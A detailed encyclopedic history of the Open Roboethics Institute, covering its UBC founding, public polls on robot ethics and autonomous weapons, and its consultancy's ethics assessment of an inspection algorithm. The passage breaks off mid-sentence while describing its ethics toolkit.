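# The Open Roboethics Institute: its history from a University of British Columbia initiative to a Canadian nonprofit

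## How did the Open Roboethics initiative begin at the University of British Columbia?

The Open Roboethics Institute (ORI) is a Canadian nonprofit that works on the ethical and social effects of robots and artificial intelligence. Its website describes it as a community builder and resource creator, and it offers workshops, lectures, discussion groups and free toolkits. It began in 2012 as the Open Roboethics initiative (ORi, with a small i), a volunteer group that formed around AJung Moon, then a graduate student in mechanical engineering at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. The group spent much of its early years polling the public about robots. According to its *About Us* page, it incorporated in 2017, and its directors launched a consultancy in the process. The consultancy was separate from the institute and short-lived.

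Before 2017, ORi was not separately incorporated and operated within the university. The letterhead of the Open Roboethics initiative (2015) gave the street address and telephone number of UBC's Department of Mechanical Engineering.

Roboethics is the study of the ethical, legal and social questions raised by designing and using robots. Capurro (2011), in *The Quest for Roboethics*, credits the word to the Italian engineer Gianmarco Veruggio, who later helped to propose ORi. The field held its first congress at San Remo in 2004, according to IRI's *Outreach initiative*, a short history by a Barcelona robotics institute. Its questions range from whether a robot could have rights to how a delivery robot should behave in a corridor, and Moon was interested in practical questions like the second. Moon's own research field, human-robot interaction, studies how people and robots behave towards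 each other, such as how a robot should hand someone an object or show that it is about to move. Engineers in that field face ethical questions even if they don't look for them, because somebody has to decide what counts as polite or fair before a robot can act that way.

### Moon, Van der Loos and the CARIS laboratory

Moon came to UBC with a degree in mechatronics (the mix of mechanical, electrical and software engineering behind most robots) and a minor in philosophy, both from the University of Waterloo. In UBC's student profile *AJung Moon*, she recalled that she had cared about roboethics since her undergraduate days but hadn't known how to make a difference in it. Her mentors told her that influencing the ethics of robots required an in-depth understanding of the technology. Machiel Van der Loos, a UBC mechanical engineer, showed her that robotics research could serve that purpose,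 and she said graduate school was the obvious choice after that.

Van der Loos, an engineer trained in Lausanne and at Stanford, designed robot interfaces and worked mainly on robots for rehabilitation, but he also listed roboethics among his research subjects. He and Elizabeth Croft both belonged to the Collaborative Advanced Robotics and Intelligent Systems (CARIS) Laboratory, and together they supervised Moon's doctorate. *Yesterday's Tomorrow*, in UBC Alumni Magazine, later describes Croft as the lab's director and an ORi board member. By the spring of 2012, when Moon was still a master's student, she was also running a blog called the Roboethics Info Database and the Twitter account @RoboEthics, according to her entry in University of Miami School of Law's *Speakers & Authors*.

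Moon's laboratory work was about small conflicts, such as when a person and a robot reach for the same thing at the same moment and one has to give way. People usually resolve this by hesitating, with a short jerk of the hand that shows they have noticed. Moon designed robot movements that imitate this hesitation. The robot needs some rule about whose turn it is, even though most people wouldn't call the situation an ethical dilemma.

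In UBC News' *The ethical robot* (2012), Moon described two ways the CARIS Lab was approaching the problem. One was to make robots communicate better, so that people understood what a robot was about to do and could settle a conflict with it on the spot. The other, which ORi grew out of, was for designers to ask many people beforehand what they would find acceptable.

### The survey with Peter Danielson

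Moon had already tried it once, using N-Reasons, an online survey tool developed by Peter Danielson, a philosopher who directed UBC's W. Maurice Young Centre for Applied Ethics. For *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics* (2011), Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos used the tool to ask around 300 people nine questions about robots.

In an N-Reasons poll, a respondent votes Yes, No or Neutral and must also give a reason, either by writing one or by voting for one that an earlier respondent wrote. New reasons come in quickly at first, but the list stops growing once most people find that someone else has already made their point. The arguments therefore come from the respondents, whereas in a conventional survey experts chosen by the researchers supply them, which may bias the answers.

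Three of the nine questions got a full analysis. Voters opposed arming remote-controlled Predator drones with lethal weapons for combat by 53% to 35%, and opposed developing a fully autonomous version of the same armed aircraft by 81% to 9%. On the third question, about a Japanese robot that bathes old people, 66% agreed that robots should replace humans for some physical care and 7% disagreed.

Moon and colleagues concluded that people first judge whether a robot has too much autonomy for its job, then weigh costs and benefits if the autonomy seems acceptable. The two drone questions support this fairly well because they differed mainly in autonomy, although everyone saw them in the same order and may have judged the autonomous drone partly by contrast. The bath robot is weaker evidence because it differs from a drone in purpose as well as autonomy, and some respondents saw it as a car wash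 for humans and hardly a robot. The reasons respondents gave also differ slightly from the conclusion. Moon and colleagues gave most prominence to the principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions, which accounted for 25% of the noes on the autonomous drone. Worry about who would bear responsibility accounted for 32%, and doubt that the machine would perform well enough accounted for 28%.

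The respondents were English-speaking internet users who volunteered, many of them through blogs, Facebook groups and robotics mailing lists. The percentages therefore describe only those volunteers, and the list of reasons is probably more reliable. The team had also recruited experts and lay people separately to see whether they would reason differently. They mostly did not, and the popular reasons appeared in every group. This mattered for the team's next step, because a project that asks the public for advice on robot design depends on people having ideas that engineers would find worth considering.

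### The proposal in Miami

On 22 April 2012, five months after the survey paper appeared online, the Open Roboethics proposal had a slot at We Robot, a new conference on robots and the law at the University of Miami. The programme, University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2012* (2012), lists it as a work in progress titled "Open Roboethics: Establishing an Online Community for Accelerated Policy and Design Change". Three of its five authors, Moon, Van der Loos and Ergun Calisgan, came from mechanical engineering at UBC. The other two, Veruggio of Italy's National Research Council and Fiorella Operto of the School of Robotics in Genoa, were Italians who had been in roboethics since it began. The conference's archive, University of Miami School of Law's *Video Archive of We Robot 2012*, has a recording of the session but no paper, though Moon later cited a paper with the same title.

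The word "open" came from open-source software. Capurro, who kept updating his survey of roboethics online for years, reproduces an early self-description in which ORi names Wikipedia and Linux as its models. Volunteers had built an encyclopaedia and an operating system by mass collaboration, and ORi wanted to find out whether discussions of roboethics, and robot designs themselves, could benefit in the same way. Its means was to be a website where policy makers, engineers, users and other stakeholders could freely share material. (A stakeholder, in ORi's usage, is anyone who makes, uses, regulates or is affected by a technology.)

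The community was supposed to speed up the process of turning public opinion into rules and robot designs. Moon pointed out in the UBC News article that existing engineering standards did not govern the ethical use or behaviour of robots, while robots were already appearing in homes, care centres and wars. She planned for people to post their views online, where designers would hear them and policy makers could draw on them. In what would have been the most original part of the plan, ORi also hoped to share simulation and benchmarking platforms on which designers anywhere could test a robot's behaviour against what people had said was acceptable.

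The comparison with open-source software is limited. A Linux contributor changes the product, and other people can run the new code to see whether it works. Ethical disagreements can't be tested this way, and a visitor who fills in a survey changes only a number. N-Reasons, in which respondents wrote the arguments themselves, was arguably closer to Wikipedia than ORi's initial survey was.

The website was still to come on 18 December 2012, eight months after Miami. In a UBC News article of that date, Moon wrote that she and her colleagues "will launch" the initiative, with the online space to follow "in the near future". The proposal and the group behind it date from 2012, but the public launch came at the very end of that year or later.

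### The elevator pilot

To show that the idea could work, the group chose the example of a delivery robot that needs to use an elevator. This was another form of Moon's laboratory problem, in which a person and a robot need the same thing and only one can have it. Moon's Robohub article *What should a robot do?* (2014) links the survey to the 2012 proposal and the programming of the robot to a follow-up paper for We Robot 2013 at Stanford. Calisgan was its first author, and Croft, Camilla Bassani and Fausto Ferreira joined the original five.

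In the scenario the robot is carrying mail and cannot share the elevator with a person. The researchers varied three things. The person could be standing with empty hands, carrying something heavy or using a wheelchair; could be waiting outside the elevator or already riding in it; and the mail could be urgent or not. Three times two times two gives twelve scenarios. For each one, eight people ranked four possible behaviours in an online survey:

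- The robot yields, and tells the person that it will take the next elevator.
- It does nothing and stays where it is.
- It refuses to yield, announces that it has urgent mail, asks the person to get out, and takes the elevator.
- It opens a dialogue, in which it explains that its errand is urgent and asks whether the person is in a hurry.

The researchers used the rankings to identify the most and least appropriate behaviour in each scenario, then trained a learning algorithm to choose the most appropriate one. The algorithm tried different behaviours in each scenario, receiving the largest positive reward for the one respondents liked best and the largest negative reward for the one they liked least, until it reliably chose the favourite. The team then installed the trained system on UBC's PR2, a wheeled, two-armed research robot made by Willow Garage. The PR2 identified which of the twelve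 scenarios best matched its situation and did what respondents had preferred there.

When the mail was urgent, respondents preferred dialogue and considered doing nothing the least appropriate behaviour. This held for every kind of person, inside or outside the elevator. When the mail was not urgent, respondents wanted the robot to yield, whoever the person was, and liked it least when the robot refused to.

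Moon took this to suggest that ethical behaviour depends heavily on context and communication, and that robots able to negotiate might do better than robots with fixed principles. In an interview for The Tyee's *Robo Ethics Not Science Fiction* (2014), she doubted that a robot could make the right decision alone, because people do not fully agree on what that decision is, and said that the robot should consult them.

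The pilot supports that view less than it might seem to. Of the factors the researchers varied, urgency is the only one that Moon reports as changing the top answer, so two rules cover the results. The robot should start a dialogue if the mail is urgent and give way if it isn't. A preference for dialogue also leaves open what the robot should do if the person is in a hurry too. In Moon's description, the robot says its errand is urgent both when it refuses to give way and when it starts a dialogue, which would be untrue in six of the twelve scenarios. If the survey used that wording throughout, respondents may have rejected those options in the non-urgent scenarios because the robot was lying.

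The sample of eight people was also too small to measure public opinion precisely. Even if all eight had agreed on an answer and had been a random sample of the public, which Moon does not suggest, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of the public that agrees would reach down to 63%. If six of the eight had agreed, it would run from about 35% to 97%. Nor can eight people show whether wheelchair users, whose opinions would be the most useful in this scenario, see the matter differently from everyone else.

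A sample of eight is enough to show that a physical robot can act on survey answers. That was worth demonstrating as engineering, even if the learning step was not strictly necessary. With twelve scenarios and a known favourite in each, a simple table would have produced the same behaviour. Learning would become useful when a robot met situations that nobody had asked about. The Open Roboethics Institute described the work more boldly in *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?*, saying that it had managed to put stakeholders' moral and social norms into the design process and telling readers that their answers would directly affect how a robot behaves. For eight respondents, that was literally true. The pilot was too small to raise the harder question of whether the most popular answer among a large and divided public is also the right one.

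The ethics pilot was about whether a robot should get into an elevator. Calisgan, Croft and Van der Loos also worked on the engineering needed to ride one, in a separate project by Troniak, Sattar and colleagues (2013). The robot in that project had to map its surroundings, find the elevator door, press the call button, enter, press the button for its floor and get out at the right one. The eight people who wrote the 2013 paper on the ethics pilot later published the study as a chapter of the 2016 book *Robot Law*, with Moon's name first.

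### Who founded it?

Moon's title varies between sources. She is "co-founder" in her 2014 Robohub biography, "a Founder" in a 2015 biography on the Open Roboethics Institute website, and "a founding member" in the UBC alumni magazine. The institute's own history now describes her as the founder, who led it for ten years. In her student profile, which dates from her doctoral years, Moon already said that she "started" the organisation. In the next sentence, she credited the UBC experts and roboticists who had helped to start it.

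Both "founder" and "co-founder" are fair descriptions of Moon. Her name comes first on the 2012 proposal, and she did most of the public explaining. But she was a master's student at the time, and the proposal also listed a senior engineer from her laboratory and two established figures in roboethics.

The institute thanks Croft, Van der Loos, Veruggio, Operto and Jason Millar as "founding members and advisors", without saying who was which. Calisgan is not listed, which is odd for someone who signed the 2012 proposal and was first author of the 2013 paper. Millar is listed, although he signed neither. He was a doctoral student in philosophy at Queen's University, and on the morning of the Open Roboethics session in Miami, he and the law professor Ian Kerr had presented a paper there on handing decisions over to expert robots. The alumni magazine traces ORi to the conversation at that conference,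 which may be how Millar became involved, but a proposal with five authors in two countries must have been under way before the conference began.

Shalaleh Rismani, now the institute's executive director, seems to have joined later. Rismani is not listed as an author on the 2012 proposal, the 2013 paper or the book chapter. The institute's history first mentions Rismani as a director, alongside Moon and Millar, at the incorporation in 2017, and does not include the date Rismani joined.

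## What did the volunteer group do, and who paid for it?

After the elevator pilot, ORi began surveying more people. In April 2014, with help from the robotics news and commentary website Robohub, it announced a series of questionnaires about self-driving cars in the site's *Reader poll* (2014). For each one, ORi published a short scenario with a few questions, readers had about two weeks to answer, and the volunteers then wrote a post about the results for Robohub and ORi's own website. ORi often asked readers to give reasons for their answers, as Moon had done in the N-Reasons survey.

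The first poll had 114 respondents. According to Robohub's *What do people think about autonomous cars* (2014), they came from Robohub's readers and the two groups' social media networks. ORi's members also worked on things other than polls. Moon, for instance, helped organise a workshop on the policy and ethics of human-robot interaction in Portland, Oregon, in March 2015. But most of the evidence ORi later took to governments came from the polls.

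### The Tunnel Problem

In June 2014 ORi asked readers about the Tunnel Problem, a scenario Jason Millar had recently written about. You are alone in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, about to enter a narrow tunnel. A child tries to run across the road, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can go straight on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill you. ORi asked what the car should do, how hard the question was, and who should decide how cars respond.

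ORi reported in *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die* (Robohub, 2014) that just over 110 people answered, 93 men and 20 women. Of these, 64% wanted the car to go straight on and 36% wanted it to swerve. Nearly half (48%) found the question easy, with similar shares among those who chose each option. Asked who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and only 12% the manufacturer or designer.

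A week later, ORi reported respondents' reasons in Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014). Among those who would let the child die, 32% blamed the child for being somewhere unsafe, and 20% thought a car should put its passenger first, in some cases because the passenger had bought it. Another 13% argued that fewer people would buy cars that might sacrifice them, which would be worse for society overall. Among those who would swerve, 36% gave altruistic reasons, 14% said the child had more years to live, and 11% thought passengers accept a risk when they get into the car.

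These reasons are more useful to a designer than the 64%, but some of them came from very few people. Only about 40 respondents wanted to swerve, so 14% of them is about six people. Another 14% of this group rejected the scenario, saying the car should be able to slow down in time, and some of the altruists expected to survive a crash that ORi had described as fatal.

ORi took the results as support for Millar's view that there are limits to what manufacturers should decide for users. However, Millar had suggested this in the article that introduced the problem, so anyone who read it before voting had already seen one side of the argument. Five volunteers, including Shalaleh Rismani, analysed the poll, so Rismani had joined by mid-2014.

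### The care robot and the drink

Some respondents to the car poll said that a car should protect them because they had paid for it. This led ORi to run another poll, asking in Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot* (2015) whether ownership should matter for care robots too.

In one scenario, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too frail to fetch things for herself, tells her care robot to bring her a drink, although her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. In the other, Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old who has had a stroke, asks his robot for junk food against his doctor's advice. ORi asked how often the robot should obey, from never to always, both if the patient owned it and if somebody else did.

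It received 325 responses. ORi reported in Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink* (2015) that more than three quarters of respondents thought a robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if somebody else did. Almost half of those who had said "always" for a patient's own robot said "never" for one owned by somebody else. Yet when ORi asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on its owner, respondents split evenly.

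This is probably the best of the polls, because the same people answered both versions. Changing the owner changed many of their answers, and an unusual sample distorts that comparison less than it distorts a single percentage. Seeing the two versions together may still have prompted people to treat ownership as important. The even split on the direct question can be consistent with the drop, because the half who think ownership matters could account for all of it.

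Moon used the example again two years later, when she testified to a Canadian Senate committee. The Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology* (2017) records her telling senators that most participants thought the robot should fetch the drink if the patient owned the robot. Her summary left out the qualification "at least some of the time", which engineers would need. Several respondents had suggested compromises, such as having the robot refuse once or twice before obeying, or having the patient and doctor program it together.

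### The 2015 weapons survey

ORi's most ambitious poll was about lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without a human making the decision. ORi compared them with remotely operated weapons, such as existing military drones, where a person at a distance decides whether to use lethal force. Volunteers made the survey available in 14 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. In Open Roboethics initiative's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), released on 9 November, ORi reported 1,002 responses from 54 countries. The six main questions produced these results:

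| What ORi asked | Main results | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| If your country goes to war, would you support its using autonomous weapons over remotely operated ones? | No: 71% | 1,000 |
| Would you rather be under attack by autonomous weapons than by remotely operated ones? | No: 60% | 1,002 |
| If there is to be an international ban on certain types, which type do you feel most strongly about? | All of them: 67%; none: 14% | 957 |
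| What is the main reason for supporting these weapons? | There is no valid reason: 32%; they protect soldiers from physical harm: 18% | 923 |
| What is the main reason for rejecting them? | Humans should always make life-and-death decisions: 34% | 924 |
| Should anyone develop or use them? | No: 56% | 915 |

ORi also reported that 85% opposed offensive use, although it never asked about offensive use alone. It combined two groups from the last question: the 56% who rejected the weapons altogether, and the 29% who would allow them only for defence or would develop them but never use them. Adding the groups is fair, but about a third of the 85% accepted autonomous weapons in some form.

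The 67% figure for a complete ban is less reliable because the question assumed that something would be banned, making it a poor test of whether people wanted a ban at all. When asked at the end whether anyone should develop or use the weapons, only 56% said no. Dropouts can't explain the difference. Even if all 42 people who left between the two questions had favoured a complete ban, at least 75 others must have chosen to ban every type and then given an answer other than a plain no.

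Between those two questions, respondents had to consider reasons for and against the weapons. ORi chose this order to see whether the reasons changed people's minds. But it hadn't asked the final question beforehand, so it couldn't distinguish a change of mind from an effect of the wording. Millar and Moon later criticised the order themselves, writing in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that the questions about reasons could have biased the last answer and should ideally have come at the end. They also agreed that open-ended questions would have worked better, but the practical limits of translation had ruled them out.

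### The Martens Clause and the statement in Geneva

ORi thought public opinion on autonomous weapons mattered because of the Martens Clause, which has appeared in treaties on the law of war since 1899. The clause protects people in cases that existing law does not cover, through "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". No treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons, so if the public found them abhorrent, campaigners could argue that this counted against the weapons in law.

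The argument makes two claims, and lawyers and political scientists dispute both. The first is that the public conscience has legal force of its own. According to a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017), human rights organisations have often preferred this broad reading, while some authorities favour a more moderate one. The second is that a poll can reveal the public conscience. Even Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, wrote in 2018 that polls are not sufficient by themselves, partly because the questions can influence the answers and people can answer without any moral reflection.

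On 13 November 2015, Moon presented the survey in Geneva at the annual meeting of countries that belong to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and its members were deciding whether and how to keep discussing autonomous weapons. Robohub published the text of her speech in *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to United Nations CCW* (2015). She gave the delegates the figures of 71%, 67% and 85%, and said that earlier surveys had mainly covered English speakers.

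She also told them that there was no agreed definition of "public conscience" and that it would be inappropriate to treat a single survey as an accurate measure of it. She argued only that governments could not follow the public conscience without listening to the public. The meeting ended with a decision to hold another informal meeting of experts the following April, though ORi didn't claim to have influenced that decision.

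### Who chose to answer

ORi's polls also had a sampling problem, separate from Moon's caveat about what a poll can measure. Anyone with the link could take the weapons survey. ORi advertised it to robotics enthusiasts in Robohub's *Should robots make life/death decisions* (2015), and volunteers shared it around the world. People who already had strong feelings about killer robots were presumably more likely to see it and answer.

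This could change the percentages a great deal. If the public were evenly divided over a complete ban, but supporters were twice as likely to take the survey, 67% of respondents would favour a ban, which is what ORi found. Nobody knows the size or direction of the actual imbalance, so the usual margin of error for a sample of 1,000 (about three percentage points) doesn't apply.

The mix of countries was also accidental. The United States and Canada supplied 370 of the 1,002 responses, and South Korea, Mexico and the United Kingdom another 213. The other 49 countries averaged fewer than nine responses each. The survey was not offered in Hindi, although ORi said it had covered all the major languages. The mix matters if opinion differs between countries, and a later experiment suggests that it does. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports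 that, among people surveyed in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, support for the weapons was highest in China.

Open Roboethics initiative's *2015 Report* (2015) acknowledged part of this, stating that ORi had not collected representative numbers of responses from all 54 countries, and it usually referred to "our respondents" or "our participants". The publicity was less careful. The University of British Columbia titled its press release *Most people want fully autonomous weapons banned* (2015), and ORi's admission about the sample appeared on Robohub under the headline *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned*. Moon's speech in Geneva also moved from "our participants" to a conclusion about "the public".

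More volunteers would not have solved the problem. The Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later put car dilemmas like the Tunnel Problem to some 2.3 million people, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. Its participants were also volunteers, although it had about 20,000 times as many as ORi.

Polls with better samples broadly agreed with ORi's. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter had found in a nationally representative survey that 55% of Americans opposed the trend towards autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), the polling company Ipsos later questioned nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, with representative samples in 18 of them, and found that 62% opposed the use of such weapons while 21% supported it. The questions differed,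 so these polls can't confirm ORi's exact figures, but they make it likely that ORi was right about which side had more support.

It is unclear how firmly people hold these opinions. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans' support for autonomous weapons rose when he told them the weapons would protect troops or work better than the alternatives, and he concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given people only arguments in favour of the weapons, and so had measured when they set their moral concerns aside. Horowitz replied a week later in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had tested whether context shapes opinion and had never claimed to measure the public conscience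 directly. He also called for more representative surveys outside the United States that would build on ORi's work.

Millar and Moon mostly agreed with Carpenter. They argued that if a question mentions protecting soldiers, people may answer based on their feelings about soldiers, regardless of the weapon. ORi's first two questions avoid this fairly well, since they ask people to choose between two weapons that differ in who decides to kill. This makes the 71% more informative about autonomy than a yes or no to killer robots would be, though it doesn't make the respondents any more typical.

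### Who paid

Moon told the Senate committee on 4 May 2017 that ORi had relied mostly on volunteers for five years and that most of its funding was her own Vanier scholarship, a federal award for doctoral students. The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) had given her the scholarship for research on human-robot interaction that "really didn't have much to do with ethics".

ORi and the university both named NSERC as the weapons survey's funder, but neither specified a grant. They may have meant Moon's scholarship or money that the laboratory already had. Much of the support for the survey was not financial. The university hosted ORi, and 19 people besides Moon helped with the translations.

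Moon attributed the lack of grants to a gap between NSERC, which funds science and engineering, and the Canadian Institutes of Health Research. Neither had a tradition of supporting ethics as part of engineering. She thought the problem might be partly cultural, because applicants believed proposals about technical innovation were more likely to succeed than those about ethics. Her explanation is plausible but incomplete, because she didn't tell the senators whether ORi had tried Canada's third federal research council, which covers the social sciences and humanities.

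The government had just announced $125 million for a national AI strategy. Moon welcomed the funding, but she had not seen how a small organisation working on ethics would get any of it.

The shortage of money probably affected the research as well as the group's prospects. An open survey link costs almost nothing, but polling companies charge for representative samples, and 54 of them would have been far beyond a doctoral student's means. A scholarship also ends with the degree, and volunteers find jobs or move away. ORi could continue for a while with volunteers and a website, but it needed income other than research grants to employ anyone or plan more than a year or two ahead. By the time of the hearing, it was trying one possible source, a subsidiary that would assess the ethics of companies' products.

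## How did the initiative become an institute with a consultancy beside it?

When the volunteer group incorporated as a nonprofit in 2017, it became the Open Roboethics Institute, with Moon, Jason Millar and Shalaleh Rismani as directors. Moon was already using the new name at the Senate hearing that May.

In the process, the Open Roboethics Institute (ORI) launched Generation R Consulting Inc., a company that sold ethics assessments of AI systems. Moon was its chief executive and co-founder, and Rismani was its chief innovation officer. *How can we design ethical AI systems*, a set of slides by Rismani from 2018, presented Moon, Millar and Rismani as one team. The company and the institute had the same address on University Boulevard in Vancouver but were separate organisations. ORI did some consulting and research for others under its own name, but it did not become a consultancy itself.

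The legal relationship between the institute and the consultancy is unclear. Moon told the senators that ORI had "a subsidiary" doing ethics assessments for companies, which would mean that the nonprofit owned or controlled the business. When the two later merged, Generation R Consulting called ORI its "sister-company and non-profit", which suggests that the same people ran both and neither owned the other. Only ownership records would settle the question. "Sister company" is perhaps the safer term, because it comes from a written notice, whereas Moon mentioned the subsidiary while answering a question about something else.

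### Why sell ethics assessments?

Moon explained the reasoning at the same hearing. She said that no governing body required companies to put a product through an ethics process, and that a company that wanted one would struggle to find anyone able to provide it. According to the evidence published by the Senate of Canada, she said only "a handful of individual experts" had the right training.

Senator Marie-Françoise Mégie suggested that companies could go to the research ethics committees that hospitals already have, at no cost. Moon doubted it. The board at UBC had reviewed her experiments, but only as experiments in one controlled setting. A company's robot would go into people's homes and care facilities, where it would raise different problems. A startup also could not afford to set up its own ethics board.

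ORI planned to develop a framework systematic enough to use on one company, then on another. If that worked, it could offer the framework to everyone. The consultancy was therefore a way to develop the framework as well as to earn money.

### The algorithm at the BC Safety Authority

Generation R's best documented client was the BC Safety Authority, which soon afterwards changed its name to Technical Safety BC. It oversees equipment such as boilers, elevators and electrical systems in British Columbia. Its safety officers "can't be everywhere at once", as its vice president Ab van Poortvliet put it on its blog, so it relies on estimates of risk to decide where they should go.

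The officers already had software to help them choose, called the Resource Allocation Program (RAP). It scored each permit by adding up a fixed set of factors, each with a fixed weight, and sorted the electrical permits into three groups. With thresholds of 80 and 200, for example, the program would waive an inspection that scored below 80, label one above 200 "mandatory", and leave the rest to the officer's discretion.

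The authority was testing a machine-learning replacement. Officers rate the hazards they find from 0 to 5. The new program would learn from past inspections to estimate the probability that an officer would find a hazard rated 3 or higher at a given site.

Generation R Consulting delivered its assessment, *Ethics Analysis of Predictive Algorithms*, on 31 July 2017. The consultants studied the technology, the working relationships around it and the values of the people involved. They interviewed 21 people at the authority, including safety officers, managers, software developers and senior leaders. Then they looked for places where the new program could bring people's values into conflict, and suggested design, business or policy decisions that might help.

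Generation R did not interview the public or the "duty holders", the people and companies responsible for the equipment, because it considered both groups outside the scope of the project. The omission was surprising for people who had spent five years asking the public about robots, and it left out the contractors who would suffer most if the algorithm treated them unfairly. Richmond News' *B.C. firm tackles ethical challenges of artificial intelligence* wrongly reported that Generation R had interviewed every stakeholder group the software would affect.

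### What the consultants found

The safety officers did not trust the old program. Some thought its score measured the danger at a site, while others thought it only set the order of their work. When the consultants asked how the program calculated the score, no officer mentioned the breakdown already on their screens. One officer was frustrated at having to drive past important work "to go do something that a computer says is important". The consultants expected this distrust to carry over to the new version.

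The consultants proposed 31 points for the authority to consider. One was to drop commands such as "mandatory" and show officers the probability as information, leaving the decision to them. Another was to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each prediction. The consultants acknowledged that the algorithm could improve without this feedback. They recommended the buttons whether or not the developers fed the answers into the program, because the main purpose was to let officers influence a tool they used every day. That only works if somebody reads the feedback.

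The most serious warning was about discrimination. The consultants imagined a region where contractors of one ethnic group do most of the work and the program gives high probabilities. Officers might start to associate the group with violations and inspect it more often. They would then record more violations, the program would learn from those records, and its predictions for the region would rise again. The consultants stressed that they knew of no such discrimination at the authority, but they recommended monitoring for it.

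This loop depends partly on what the program counts. The total number of recorded violations rises with the number of inspections, even if the contractors are no more careless than anyone else. The share of inspections that find a violation is less vulnerable, but the consultants also pointed out that an officer who visits a site because of a high prediction may be more inclined to rate a hazard there as serious.

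The consultants advised the authority to decide how many false alarms and how many missed hazards it would accept. A false alarm wastes an officer's time, but a missed hazard can hurt someone, and missing one in a school is worse than missing one in a single house. The consultants also advised the authority to inspect some sites whatever the program predicted, as it already did for electrical work done by homeowners. They suggested letting clients opt out of some uses of their data, and studying the possible effects before using the predictions to judge employees' performance.

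From all this they drew five main recommendations:

- Define what the new program is for, and make the purpose clear throughout the organisation.
- Involve safety officers in the design, and find out what they need to know about how the program works.
- Decide explicitly how much autonomy to give the machine and how to handle its errors.
- Monitor how well the program works, whether officers trust it and whether it worsens discrimination.
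- Tell people what conclusions the predictions can't support, and show officers how the data they enter affect the results.

Much of this is good practice for any software project, and the consultants presented it partly as a way to get employees to accept the new tool. The points about feedback loops and errors are more specific to machine learning, and a company without that expertise could easily have missed them.

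### What changed afterwards

Catherine Roome, then chief executive of the client, Technical Safety BC, said in a testimonial that the assessment had advanced the organisation's thinking about AI "by years". In June 2018, she wrote on the organisation's blog that employees had worried about privacy, missed risks and their jobs, and that the organisation had worked with Generation R on an ethics roadmap to address this. An ethics roadmap lists a project's ethical risks and the decisions and steps that could reduce them. Soyean Kim, who led the data scientists, gave a talk on what they had learned, listed as MIT Media Lab's *Lessons Learned* (2018).

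Roome also reported that machine learning had improved the prediction of high-hazard electrical sites by 80% in tests. This improvement in the algorithm is not evidence that the ethics work succeeded. None of these accounts includes a measurement of whether officers trusted the new program more or whether it treated contractors more fairly. The consultants had recommended developing measures of transparency and trust, which would have allowed a comparison over time.

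There is some evidence of practical changes. Rismani described follow-up work on monitoring the data for bias, and a policy on what employees should do if the analysis turned up something unexpected. In BCBusiness' *It's a Good Thing*, Rismani recalled helping a client that does safety inspections, almost certainly Technical Safety BC, to leave out data prone to bias, such as where a contractor was based or how much schooling they had. The client used technical details of the equipment instead. This is the clearest known effect of the work. Leaving out that data may have weakened the predictions, because the 2017 assessment had noted that data about people's behaviour could make them stronger.

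Generation R billed the roadmap as the first of its kind. The University of British Columbia profile of Moon describes the roadmap more narrowly, as the first for a "software-based decision support system", and adds that a United Nations event in November 2017 highlighted it as a first example. Neither account compares the roadmap with anyone else's work.

The sources contain little on whether a paid assessor can be independent. The client hired Generation R and helped choose which uses of the program it would examine. The consultants also opened their assessment with a deliberately cheerful story about a safety officer of the future. But they criticised the existing software at length, and the full text is public.

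Senator Chantal Petitclerc had asked Moon in May who should oversee "the ethics of the ethics". Moon replied that it was hard to force an assessment framework on anybody because none had general agreement, but she did not name anyone who could check the assessors. Justin Long, an engineer at the AI company Skymind, told Richmond News that businesses need AI ethics consultants just as they need certified accountants. But nobody certified these consultants, and they had no agreed standard to work to.

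### The merger into ORI

Generation R lasted about two years as a separate business. Rismani still presented it as a separate company in 2018. In the spring of 2019, Open Roboethics Institute's *Sign up to receive ORI's AI ethics assessment toolkit* (2019) announced a product based on the consultancy's method under the institute's name alone. ORI's website has also stored a copy of the 2017 assessment since about July 2019. The merger therefore probably happened in 2019. Biographies are a poor guide to the date, because Stemettes' *Meet Dr AJung Moon* (2022) still called Moon the chief executive of Generation R.

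Generation R Consulting said it was joining the nonprofit to boost its work and make it "more free, open and available to everyone". It did not mention money. Both testimonials on its farewell page came from Technical Safety BC, so it is hard to tell how much other business the company had.

After the merger, the institute slightly rewrote the company's history. On the farewell page, van Poortvliet says, "I approached Generation R Consulting". In Open Roboethics Institute's *Predictive Algorithms to Support Frontline Worker Decisions*, the same testimonial begins, "I approached ORI". Roome's praise, originally for Generation R, is now for "ORI (previously Generation R)". A reader could easily conclude that the institute used to be the consultancy, but the initiative behind the institute was five years older than the company. In the same document, ORI writes that it applied the process in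 its Foresight into AI Ethics toolkit to the project, but it only released the toolkit two years after the assessment.

### A toolkit to replace the consultants

Foresight into AI Ethics (FAIE) is a free guide with which an organisation can write its own ethics roadmap. ORI released it in 2019, carrying out the plan that Moon had described to the Senate. It has three phases and eleven steps. According to the Open Roboethics Institute's *Foresight into AI Ethics in Healthcare (FAIE-H)* (2020), users consider people, values and technology throughout. The process works roughly like this:

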